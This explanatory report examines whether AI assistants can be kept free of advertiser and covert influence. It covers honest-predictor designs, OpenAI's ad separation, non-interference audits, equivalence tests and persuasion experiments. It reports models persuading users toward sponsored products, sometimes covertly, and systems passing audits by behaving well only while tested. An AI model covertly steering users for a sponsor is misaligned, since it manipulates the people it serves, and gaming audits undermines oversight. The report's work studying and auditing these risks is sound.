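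Their argument that C is small relies on consequence invariance. If training never responds to the effects of answers, it could favour dangerous predictors only if being dangerous happened to be linked to something else, such as accuracy. This is plausible, but it is not part of the proof. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

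LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues also exclude attacks that use carefully designed questions or data chosen to steer the results. The bound concerns only harms that designers specify and that take many coordinated errors, so it would not normally cover an answer that slightly favours one pension plan.

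LawZero also hasn't shown that the full design works in practice. The July paper sets out requirements for contextualization but gives no finished method, and it leaves the assumptions about language and accuracy to future experiments.

### Using an honest predictor to persuade

Some critics think LawZero draws too sharp a line between predicting and acting. If a person always makes the move that a chess program rates highest, for example, the program becomes a player. Defenders reply that an honest program would give the same ratings even if nobody ever made the moves, whereas an agent's outputs depend on what they will achieve. This is a good argument that the ratings aren't chosen for their effects, but they still determine which moves the person makes.

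An interviewer from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours raised a related objection, that anyone could easily turn the predictor into an agent by asking how likely each possible action was to achieve some goal, then taking the most promising one. Bengio replied that he intends to build agents roughly this way, but to have the same neural network also estimate the harm each action would do. He would train it not to favour actions whose harm it can't estimate reliably, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes.

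This reply concerns agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, so it doesn't help the pension customer if the company itself wants to sell her plan A. The company could write a thousand versions of its advice, use the predictor to estimate how likely she would be to choose plan A after reading each one, and show her the version with the highest figure. The predictor would have given its true estimates and had no stake in her decision, but the company would still have used it to find the version most likely to sway her.

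Bengio and colleagues treat this kind of use as misuse, which their argument doesn't cover. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could refuse questions about how people or other agents will behave. That would stop an ordinary user from running such a search, but the company might have access to the system without this restriction.

### Putting a probability into words

If the predictor tells the man choosing a clinic that there is a 73% chance clinic B is better for him, he will probably want an explanation as well as the number. Fornasiere and colleagues use a *generator* to propose hypotheses and write explanations. They say the generator needn't meet the same safety standard as the predictor, because the predictor checks what it writes. They think it doesn't matter if the generator sometimes produces misleading arguments, as long as the system can evaluate them neutrally.

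Bengio and colleagues describe a similar component, the Explainer. It proposes statements that bear on a question, and the predictor gives a probability for each. The system can then show the user these statements as its reasons.

Such a check should catch false statements if the predictor is accurate, but it is less suited to catching a biased selection of true ones. Suppose three facts favour clinic B and two favour clinic A. If the generator mentions only the three that favour clinic B, the predictor will rate every statement as almost certainly true. The prosecutor who chose which tests to order could have passed the same check. The predictor would also accept both "clinic B is probably better" and "there is more than a one in four chance that clinic A is better", although the man might react to them differently.

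Developers could ask the predictor how likely he would be to choose clinic B after reading each version. Accurate answers would show how much the wording affects his choice, but not which version is neutral, because that depends on the baseline. The guardrail wouldn't block either version unless the designers had listed a tilt towards one clinic as a harm.

How developers train the generator also matters. Bengio and colleagues want the Explainer to learn to propose statements that help the predictor explain its data, whether or not users like them. A company that turned the system into a chat assistant might be tempted to use users' ratings to improve its wording. That training would favor text that pleases users, as it does in other assistants, even if the company left the predictor unchanged.

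The company could avoid this by using a fixed sentence, such as "The probability that the better clinic for you is A is 27%, and that it is B is 73%." The generator would then have nothing to choose, and a tester could easily check that the system always used the sentence. But the man would get no reasons, so he would have to decide how far to trust the figures without knowing, for example, whether they took account of his heart condition.

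## Keeping advertisers out of the answer, and testing that they are out

Even if a conversational system gains nothing by influencing people, it can be used to influence them by someone who does, such as an advertiser who pays the company that runs it. Companies can promise to keep advertisers out of the answers, and that promise is easier to check than a claim that the system has no effect on its users, because it concerns a connection between two pieces of software rather than everything that happens in a user's mind.

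### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI began showing ads to some American users of ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that ads do not influence the answers, which the company optimises for "what's most helpful to you". According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), by the end of August tens of thousands of advertisers were using the advertising service, which was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year.

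OpenAI now says more specifically, in *Ads in ChatGPT*, that the ads and the chat model run on separate systems and that advertisers can't change or rank what ChatGPT writes. A labelled ad may appear below an answer, but by default ChatGPT can't see it.

The promise has stayed much the same, but the advertising has changed. In February OpenAI said it would show the most relevant ad first, but it now also considers how much advertisers bid. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which are business-sponsored chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an ad. OpenAI began testing them in September.

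EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a language model reads the conversation and picks candidate ads, while another system writes the reply. A delay or failure in the ad service doesn't hold up the reply. If the reply never waits for an ad, the choice of ad can hardly affect that reply, though it could still affect a later one.

### Non-interference

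In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined *non-interference* for computers that hold secrets, and their definition gives an exact way to state such a promise. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. Here, the first group is the advertisers and the second is the people who read the answers.

Let x be everything that may properly affect an answer, including the conversation so far and the version of the model. Let b be what advertisers supply, such as their ads and bids, and let r be the random numbers that the model uses to pick its words. If f(x, b, r) is the answer, non-interference means that

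f(x, b, r) = f(x, b′, r)

for every x and r, and for any two sets of advertisers' inputs b and b′. If the provider of plan A raises its bid from £1 to £100, not one word of the pension customer's answer changes. Outsiders can't hold the random numbers fixed, so they have to test a slightly weaker condition:

P(answer | x, b) = P(answer | x, b′).

Every possible answer must be equally likely whatever the advertisers do.

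Non-interference restricts the flow of information in only one direction. OpenAI's ad system reads the conversation, which the definition allows as long as nothing flows back into the answer. The definition also doesn't require the answer to be neutral. An assistant that always recommended plan A because its training text was full of praise for it would still satisfy the equation.

### Routes that the promise may leave open

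The equation holds x fixed, so advertising can still affect an answer by changing x. For example, the choice of which version to release can favour influence even when training doesn't. If people click on more ads after reading about products, a version that mentions products more often will earn more. A company that released it for this reason would have let advertising change its answers, even though the model received no bids.

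OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. That policy would rule out such a choice, but it governs how people at the company make decisions, and separate software can't enforce it. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't check whether training has tilted the answers towards a product, because they can't see the training data or the fine-tuning.

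Ads can also enter the conversation. A user can select "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, which adds the ad to the model's input. OpenAI says that advertisers don't influence what ChatGPT then says about it, but the advertiser wrote the ad that the model is now responding to. If the user lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, it can also refer to that conversation in later ones.

Ads in a language model's input can change its answers. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by doctors. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about personal health, so this exact case shouldn't arise in ChatGPT. The test still shows that labelling an ad may not prevent it from influencing a model's answer.

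Advertisers can influence users even if the model never sees an ad. The pension customer may notice an ad for plan A below one answer and then ask about plan A. The equation allows the next answer to be about plan A because her question has changed. She may also click on the ad and talk to a sponsored agent. The promise covers only ChatGPT's answers, but she may not distinguish the agent's replies from them. A pension provider can also publish flattering web pages for ChatGPT to find.

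Finally, a company that runs an assistant can tell it to favour a sponsor. OpenAI's promise forbids this, but most models would probably obey. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it.

### What sponsored persuasion can do

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much such an instruction can change what people choose. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book, which they would receive, from a real catalogue of Kindle titles. A random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

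Some people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. The rest each talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one group, the model showed sponsored books first but kept their original descriptions. In the other groups, it was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in detecting the promotion |
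|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books people named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

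When the chat showed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one, which is not significantly more than on the search page. When the model also argued for the sponsored books, that share rose by another 34 percentage points. Most of the effect therefore came from the model's own words, which OpenAI promises to keep advertisers from influencing.

The labels and the warning lowered the figure by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error is about seven points either way, so they may have had no effect or lowered it by as much as 12 points. Even with the labels and the warning, more than half of the people chose a sponsored book.

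When the model was told to persuade, with no labels and no instruction to hide its aim, only 22% of people said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. Those who did notice were usually right about which books the model had promoted. Telling the model to hide its aim made it less persuasive, but it still led about 14 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book than placement in the chat did.

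People also seemed content with the books they had been steered towards. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead of the book, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups didn't differ significantly. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five points in the groups that had faced persuasion, so most of those who had wanted the book still wanted it.

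Choosing a free e-book is a minor decision, and many readers would be happy with any of several titles. Someone choosing a pension might resist more, or might rely on the assistant more because she knows less about the options. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 steered people towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. This time 61% noticed the steering, but about 36% would still have chosen differently if the model had favoured the other product. The effect remained significant among people who had noticed.

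OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had had no impact on its own measures of consumer trust. That is good news about the ads, but it would be weak evidence that the answers were independent, because people in the e-book experiment were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search page even when the chatbot was working for a sponsor.

### Overlap between ads and answers

Users can't be relied on to notice a sponsor's influence, so someone has to test for it. In *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, Deda (2026) analysed 50,006 US commercial prompts for the marketing-software firm SE Ranking. Search Engine Land reports that ChatGPT's answers cited 3.63% of the advertisers whose ads appeared below them, and that 4.44% of responses mentioned an advertiser's brand.

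This is reasonable evidence against crude favouritism. If ChatGPT promoted whoever had bought the ad, it would surely name them more often. But the figures can't show that ads have no effect, because they don't include a baseline. If the same answers would have named these brands 3% of the time without advertising, ads have raised their mentions by half. An answer can also help an advertiser without naming it, for example by leaving out a rival.

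A better test would change the advertising and keep everything else the same. ChatGPT's free plan makes a partial version possible, because users can turn ads off in exchange for lower usage limits. OpenAI says that turning ads off doesn't change how ChatGPT answers. To check this, a tester could open many free accounts, turn ads off in a random half and ask them all the same questions. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a similar approach, in which researchers used 91 simulated accounts to study who sees the ads.

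That comparison would show whether answers differ when ads are on, but not whether one advertiser's spending affects them. To test that, a tester could buy ads for a small pension provider, run them only in randomly chosen hours, and compare the answers given with and without them. This test wouldn't reveal whether the system favours a company that spends millions.

### An audit with paired inputs

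Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, worked out the statistics for a test of this kind. Their audit checks any rule of the form "the system should behave similarly under inputs x and x′". In one of their examples, a platform should show left-leaning and right-leaning users similar articles with medical advice on COVID-19. For the pension assistant, the two inputs could be the same question with and without a high bid from the provider of plan A.

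They define "similarly" in terms of what users do. A system has *decision robustness* if nobody could tell with high confidence, from users' decisions, which of the two inputs it had received. The auditor never sees these decisions and only needs to run the system and read what comes out. The audit has four steps:

1. Choose a pair of inputs, x and x′, that differ only in the thing that shouldn't matter.
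2. Run the system on each and collect m outputs per input.
3. From each set of outputs, estimate θ, the list of numbers that describes how the outputs are distributed. Use the most precise estimator that is right on average.
4. Calculate how far apart the two estimates are, and fail the system if the gap is too large.

In symbols, with θ̂ and θ̂′ for the two estimates, the system fails if

(θ̂ − θ̂′)ᵀ I(θ̂) (θ̂ − θ̂′) ≥ (2/m) · χ²ᵣ(1 − ε).

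I(θ̂) is the Fisher information, which measures how much a single output reveals about θ. The same gap counts for more when outputs vary less. On the right, r is how many numbers θ contains, and ε is the false-alarm rate, the chance of failing a system that treats both inputs alike. χ²ᵣ(1 − ε) is a threshold from a standard statistical table.

### From content to decisions

An auditor can draw conclusions about users' decisions without watching anybody decide, because the bid can affect a user's decision only by affecting what she reads. Suppose someone could tell from users' choices whether the provider had made a high bid. An auditor with the answers could show them to the same users, watch what they chose and reach the same conclusion. So if nobody can infer the bid from the answers, nobody can infer it from the decisions either.

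The argument can also be put in numbers. Let P(z | x) be the probability of answer z, and P(a | z) the probability that a user chooses option a after reading it. Then

P(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(a | z).

Only the first factor depends on the input. Let d be the largest difference between the two inputs in the probability of any set of answers. However the user decides, even if they believe everything they are told, P(a | x) and P(a | x′) can't differ by more than d, because P(a | z) always lies between 0 and 1. If d is 0.02, changing that answer in response to a high bid can lead at most two more customers in every 100 to choose plan A.

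Small differences can add up in a long conversation. If d is 0.02 for each of 20 answers, the difference over the whole conversation can be at most 0.40, although the real effect would probably be much smaller.

The argument also assumes that the bid can affect the user only through the answer. In ChatGPT, however, a higher bid can also change which ad appears below the answer. The customer might choose plan A because of the ad, even if every answer were the same. The audit can therefore support a claim about the answers but not about the whole screen.

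### What it takes to pass

Suppose a tester scores each answer for how strongly it favours plan A, and the scores for a given input vary around their average with a variance of 1. Then θ is a single number, the average score, and the Fisher information is 1. For a 5% false-alarm rate the threshold χ² is 3.84, so the system passes if the two measured averages differ by less than

√(2 × 3.84 / m).

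The limit is about 0.196 with 200 answers per input and about 0.062 with 2,000, so ten times as much testing makes it only about three times as strict.

These limits apply to the measured difference, which is partly due to chance. A system with a larger true difference may be lucky and pass. The chances of passing are roughly as follows:

| True difference in average score | With 200 answers per input | With 2,000 answers per input |
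|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 48% | Under 1% |

An assistant that favoured the bidder by 0.1 would pass the smaller audit five times out of six. The 5% false-alarm rate limits how often companies are falsely accused, but it doesn't limit how often a real violation is missed.

Cen and Shah prove that, when θ is a single number and m is large, no other unbiased test with the same false-alarm rate would catch more violations. (A test is unbiased if it raises the alarm more often when there is a difference than when there isn't.) So if a difference is too small for the audit to find reliably in 200 answers, nobody could reliably infer it from the decisions of someone who had read 200 answers. But the provider of plan A can profit from a tilt without detecting its effect on any one customer, because a tilt too small to find in 200 answers can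 still earn the provider a lot of money over ten million answers.

A company could also pass the test by making its answers more erratic. If the variance of the scores rises from 1 to 4, the limit for 200 answers doubles to 0.392, so a company that failed with a measured difference of 0.3 would probably pass with the same average tilt. Cen and Shah see this as a benefit, because on social media more variance can mean a more diverse feed. The benefit is harder to see in pension advice. If every extra point in favour of plan A wins the same number of customers, the provider gains as much as before.

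A company that wanted to show the difference was small, not just undetected, would need an equivalence test with a fixed limit on the difference.

### How far free text fits the assumptions

The audit's guarantee depends on several assumptions. The outputs for each input must be independent draws from one distribution, and that distribution must belong to a known family that θ describes completely. There must be many outputs. The system must also behave for the auditor as it does for everyone else.

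Independence is easiest to arrange for single answers, because a tester can start a new conversation each time with memory turned off. Answers within one conversation depend on each other, and a longer conversation is also where an advertiser would have the most opportunity to influence a user gradually. Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, replace independence with a model in which each item in a feed depends on the one before it. That is more realistic for feeds, but a reply in a chat can depend on everything both sides have written so far.

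Outputs also have to come from the same distribution throughout the test. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand bias, notes that commercial systems' answers vary over time and between places as companies update their models and indexes. If a tester collected all the high-bid answers on Monday and all the low-bid answers on Friday, an update on Wednesday could look like the effect of the bid. Collecting both kinds in random order during the same hours avoids this.

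Assuming a known family of distributions is a much bigger problem. Nobody can describe all possible pension answers with a short list of numbers, so a tester has to reduce each answer to a score, such as whether it recommends plan A. The result then covers only what the score measures. Two sets of answers could recommend plan A equally often, while only one reminded customers that inflation would shrink the plan's payments. The proof about decisions would no longer apply, because customers read the whole answer and not the score.

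Testers can look for differences that nobody thought to score by training a program to predict, from the full text, whether an answer came from the high-bid or low-bid group. If it does better than chance on answers that weren't used in training, the bid has affected the text. If it doesn't, the groups may be alike or the program may not be good enough, so this method is better at exposing interference than at ruling it out.

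Testers also have to test the version people use. They can question many models through an API, a connection that lets programs send questions directly, which is more convenient than typing into a chat window. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, evaluated 1,536 responses to shopping questions and found that the API and the chat window can differ greatly. On average, ChatGPT's API and chat window shared only 12% of their source websites. An audit through the API could miss anything a company adds to the chat window.

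In the same study, the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request, which suggests that small samples are risky. A tester who asked once with a high bid and once with a low one would often see different recommendations even if the bid had no effect. ChatGPT also stated a personal preference, as in the paper's title, in 79% of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. Bias in a stated preference would probably matter more to users than a change in the order of a list.

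Huleihel and Refael also object that a company could obey the rule only during tests. They also discuss Cen and Shah's decision to design the audit around the most gullible user imaginable, which may cause too many false alarms. They average the influence over many users instead, though they say each approach has advantages and disadvantages. An average may suit a regulator who cares about public opinion. The worst case seems a better standard for a promise that advertisers can't alter anyone's answers, because an average could hide strong steering of a small group.

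### Whether a bias is in the model or was added later

Suppose the pension assistant recommends plan A in 60 of every 100 answers, whatever anyone bids. The model may have learned this from its training text, or the company may have added software that adjusts each answer as the model writes it. No outsider can tell which from the answers alone, because both can produce the same 60 in 100.

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose one model gives "A" and "B" 50% each when it reaches the name of the plan it will recommend. A layer then multiplies A's probability by 1.2 and B's by 0.8, which makes them 60% and 40%. Another model has no layer, but after its training it gives A 60% and B 40%. The two systems recommend plan A equally often, so even a million questions wouldn't reveal which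 one has the layer.

The same is true of any text. Let p(w) be the model's probability for word w at some point in an answer, and q(w) the probability that the company wants. A layer can turn each p(w) into exactly q(w) by multiplying it by q(w)/p(w), but it can't produce a word to which the model gives zero probability. The company could also have trained a model to have the probabilities q(w), so the output is consistent with either method. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) makes the same argument and extends it to hidden instructions and web pages that the system retrieves, but does not claim that any large company secretly uses such a layer.

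A paired test partly avoids the problem. If the answers change with the bid, advertisers influence them, wherever in the system this happens. But the test can't find a bias that doesn't vary with the bid. A layer that permanently favours a partner of the company would look just like a model that learned to prefer a famous brand. Such preferences occur without advertising. *The Popular Get More Popular* found a bias towards popular brands even in models that could not search the web.

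It matters which explanation is right. A company can switch a layer on or off in seconds, for instance during an audit, but has to retrain a model to change what it has learned. People would also judge the company differently if it had added the bias deliberately.

### Signed records of the running software

To find out where a bias comes from, an auditor needs to see more than the answers. *Attestation* could help. A secure part of a computer's processor produces a signed record of the software it is running. The record contains a *hash* of each component, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the component. In Camargo's version, the record includes the time and hashes of the model, the rules that adjust its output, the settings for picking words and the rest of the serving code.

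An auditor would first inspect the software and note its hashes. The processor would then keep issuing signed records of the hashes of the software it was running, and matching hashes would show that the company was still running the inspected software. If someone added a layer of software the next day, at least one hash would change. Attestation therefore meets the objection that a company might behave well only during a test, because the checks continue afterward.

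It also allows a stronger check than sampling answers. The auditor can read the program and trace every input to the part that writes the answers. If none of them leads back to the ad system, changing a bid can't alter an answer to the same conversation, whatever the user asks. No number of sampled answers could establish that, but a paired test would still be useful in case the auditor had overlooked a connection.

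The record has to cover everything that can affect an answer. If the serving code reads its instructions from a file that staff can edit, someone could add "recommend plan A" to the file without changing the hash of the code, so the file needs a hash too. The system also has to tie each answer to the computer that signed the record. Otherwise, the company could show the auditor one machine and answer its customers from another. And everyone has to trust the maker of the processor, because the signatures depend on its secret keys.

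Attestation can't show that the software is fair. As Camargo says, a record may prove that a certain rule ran without proving that the rule was acceptable. A hash identifies a model but doesn't reveal what the model has learned, and nobody can find a preference for plan A by reading billions of numbers. The auditor could run the inspected model without the software layers around it and see whether the preference remained. If it did, the preference came from training, and the auditor would need the training data and the company's reasons for releasing that version.

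## Measuring and limiting the influence that remains

Even an assistant that advertisers can't reach will affect which pension plan its users choose. The company that runs it can't honestly promise that it has no effect, but can promise that a particular effect is small and then test that claim on users. The company can also restrict what the assistant writes, or warn users about its influence. European Union law bans some kinds of influence.

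### A claim with limits

Nobody can test the claim "our assistant does not manipulate you", because it is unclear what evidence would refute it. The company could instead claim that, among customers aged 55 to 65 who ask version 4 of the assistant to compare the two plans, the share who choose plan A within 30 days differs by less than 2 percentage points depending on which plan comes first. This claim has five parts, and each of them leaves something out:

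| Part of the claim | In this example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Plan A or plan B | How much customers decide to save |
| Users | Customers aged 55 to 65 | Younger customers |
| Baseline | The same answer with the plans in the other order | The effect of using an assistant at all |
| Period | 30 days after the conversation | Anything that customers do later |
| Largest tolerated effect | 2 percentage points | Any smaller effect |

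The last part, called the margin, depends on how much harm the company is prepared to risk. If a million customers ask about the plans, an effect just below the margin could change what almost 20,000 of them choose. That may be acceptable if both plans suit most people, but not if the wrong plan costs a typical customer £200 a month.

### Working an equivalence test

The right test for this claim is an *equivalence test*, which starts by assuming that the difference is at least as large as the margin. The company has to collect enough evidence to reject that assumption. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it can easily miss a real difference when the sample is small.

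The company sets the margin, here 2 points, before it sees any data. It then shows plan A first to a random half of the customers in the test and plan B first to the rest. It calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups and passes only if the whole interval lies between −2 and 2 points. If the true difference is 2 points or more, the company has at most a 5% chance of passing.

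The number of people needed for each order is roughly

n = 2p(1 − p) · (1.645 + 1.282)² / m²,

where p is the share who choose plan A and m is the margin. The figure 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly passing at 5%. The figure 1.282 gives the company an 80% chance of passing if the order truly makes no difference, which statisticians call 80% *power*. With p = 0.5 and m = 0.02, n is about 10,700. Halving the margin quadruples the number:

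| Margin | People needed for each order |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,700 |
| 2 points | 10,700 |
| 1 point | 42,800 |
| 0.5 points | 171,000 |

Suppose the company tests 10,700 people with each order, so that the interval extends about 1.1 points either side of the measured difference. If 50.5% choose plan A when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the interval runs from −0.6 to 1.6 points and the company passes. If the difference is 1.2 points, the interval runs from 0.1 to 2.3 and the company fails, although an ordinary test would find no significant difference. With 484 people in each group, the size of a typical academic nudge trial, the company could never pass, because the interval would extend more than 5 points either side.

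The 80% chance of passing applies only if the order has no effect. If it shifts choices by 1 point, which is well inside the margin, the company would pass only about 42% of the time. A company that expects a small effect therefore needs a larger sample or a wider margin.

The test measures only the net shift, so the company should also name groups in advance, such as customers with and without other savings, and require every group to pass. But each group then needs its own 10,700 people per order, so testing ten groups would take more than 200,000 customers.

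### Covert remarks and open argument

An assistant's influence also depends heavily on the form it takes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared two forms on the same topic in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use a chatbot they had built, and gave them four weeks to get used to it.

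For the next eight weeks, some of these people used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, which means regular government payments to everyone. It argued only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

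| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift towards the chatbot's side on a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert chatbot had few chances to influence its users' views on basic income. After five weeks, only a third of them had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the covert chatbot's users still never saw it mention basic income.

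The rarity of the covert arguments explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimate that these arguments moved the people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but they moved no further. Passing remarks seem to persuade people much less than a sustained argument does.

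Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as the other users.

Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots may be less able to persuade people covertly than many fear. Their study is good evidence about political topics that people seldom raise, but it is much less reassuring about pensions. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, whereas the pension customer raises the subject herself and has to choose a plan. Her situation is closer to that of the e-book readers, who chose sponsored books 34 points more often when a model argued for them. The researchers also deliberately kept the covert instructions restrained and used models that nobody had trained to be more persuasive.

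The experiment also does not prove that the covert effect was below 2 points, because the interval extends to 3.7. Even with 2,566 people answering the final survey, the result would have failed an equivalence test with a margin of 2 or 3 points.

### How long a result lasts

When a company passes an equivalence test, the result applies only to the model, users and topic it tested. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. Replacing one model with another could therefore push an effect past the margin, even if the company kept the same instructions.

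The same conversation can also influence some users more than others. In the eight-week study, the open conversation moved people who had supported basic income by 0.42 standard deviations, but people who had opposed it by only 0.22. A company that tested its assistant on only one of these groups would misjudge its influence on the other.

Influence also depends on the topic, so a result for pension plans wouldn't cover mortgages. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a meta-analysis of seven studies in which AI was on average about as persuasive as humans, but the results varied widely. Most of the variation came from the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

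Effects also change over time. In a side test, Velez and colleagues had their chatbot praise social media to some users they had paid to discuss it. The effect on opinions was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later. If the company measures only the later effect, it may miss a shift that mattered when customers signed their contracts.

The company should therefore attach its claim to a particular version and repeat the test after each significant update. With a 2-point margin, each test needs about 21,400 customers. A company with millions of users could easily arrange this, but an outside auditor would struggle without the company's help.

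### Eight approximations of neutrality

A company could also restrict what the assistant writes, which is usually easier to check than what users do. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) propose eight ways to do this for politics. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no system can fully achieve it because, for example, moderate views are a political position and staying silent tends to help the stronger side.

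In their formulas, M(x) is system M's reply to question x. The last column of the table is an assessment of what a tester could establish without the company's help.

| Approximation | Formal definition | Main cost | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusal*: give no answer | M(x) = ∅ | Users don't get the information they need | Yes |
| *Avoidance*: write something related that stays at least a distance k from the direct answer y* | dist(M(x), {y*}) > k | Replies can confuse people or hint at an answer | Yes, if the company publishes k and how it measures distance |
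| *Reasonable pluralism*: give all m reasonable views | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | Long answers, and weak views may look as good as strong ones | Partly, against an agreed list of views |
| *Output transparency*: give a view with bias i and describe the bias, b(i) | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | The biased answer can still sway people | The description's presence, but not easily its accuracy |
| *Uniform neutrality*: answer alike whatever the facts K or L about the user or topic | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) | Less personal advice | Yes, with paired questions |
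| *Reflective neutrality*: give a user with bias j a model with the same bias | For every user Uⱼ, use Mⱼ | Reinforces what users already think | Partly, with test accounts |
| *System transparency*: publish a description B(i) of the whole system's bias | Mᵢ, B(i) | The bias remains | The bias, but not its source |
| *Neutrality through diversity*: have n systems whose answers vary by more than k | Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k | Conflicting answers, and perhaps more misinformation | Yes, for public systems |

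Uniform neutrality is probably the most useful for an outside tester. Once someone has set a numerical threshold for "≈", it requires the same kind of comparison as the paired audit for advertisers' bids. For example, a tester could use accounts in a conservative state and a liberal one to ask how to register to vote. Like that audit, though, it would miss a bias that affects every user equally.

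Two of the other definitions don't quite capture what they are meant to. The formula for reasonable pluralism treats an answer as an unordered set of views, but a real answer has to put one view first and may give some views more space than others. The formula for diversity measures only how much systems disagree, so ten systems that all gave the same perfectly balanced answer would have zero variance and fail, while a mixture of extreme systems would pass. No single company could promise diversity either, because it depends on what its competitors build.

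Reflective neutrality is the hardest to accept as neutral. If the pension customer leans towards plan B, the assistant would too, which is very similar to flattery. Fisher and colleagues themselves warn that this approach may reinforce users' biases.

They also tested several models in 2025 to see which of the four single-answer approximations each one used. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o gave a range of views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in 20.8% of its answers. GPT-4o also sorted the answers into categories, and a check by two people found only 75% agreement, so small differences between models mean little.

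All eight approximations concern what a system writes and set no limit on how it affects the reader. A company whose assistant refuses every question about pensions, for example, would still need an equivalence test to show that the refusals had little effect on customers' choices.

### Telling users about the influence

Users might be able to resist the remaining influence if they knew about it. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this for defaults, using a hypothetical form on which people chose medical treatments in case they became too ill to decide. The form had boxes already ticked in favour of comfort for some people and in favour of prolonging life for others.

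Among people who didn't know about the defaults when they chose, 46.9% of choices about specific treatments favoured comfort when that was the default and 30.2% when it wasn't, a gap of about 17 points. Among people the researchers had told beforehand, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of about 10 points. The researchers also told this second group that other participants had the opposite default, so nobody in it had reason to take the default as advice.

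After the researchers told the first group about the defaults and gave them a blank form on which to choose again, an 11-point gap remained. Loewenstein and colleagues find these results encouraging, because a hospital can be open about a helpful default without losing most of its benefit. The same results are discouraging for a company that wants to remove its influence, because disclosing a default leaves most of its effect in place. But the choices were hypothetical, and the participants were unusually well educated.

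Labelling text as AI-written seems to do even less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans were shown AI-written arguments for public policies. Some were told that an AI had written the argument, some that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The arguments raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

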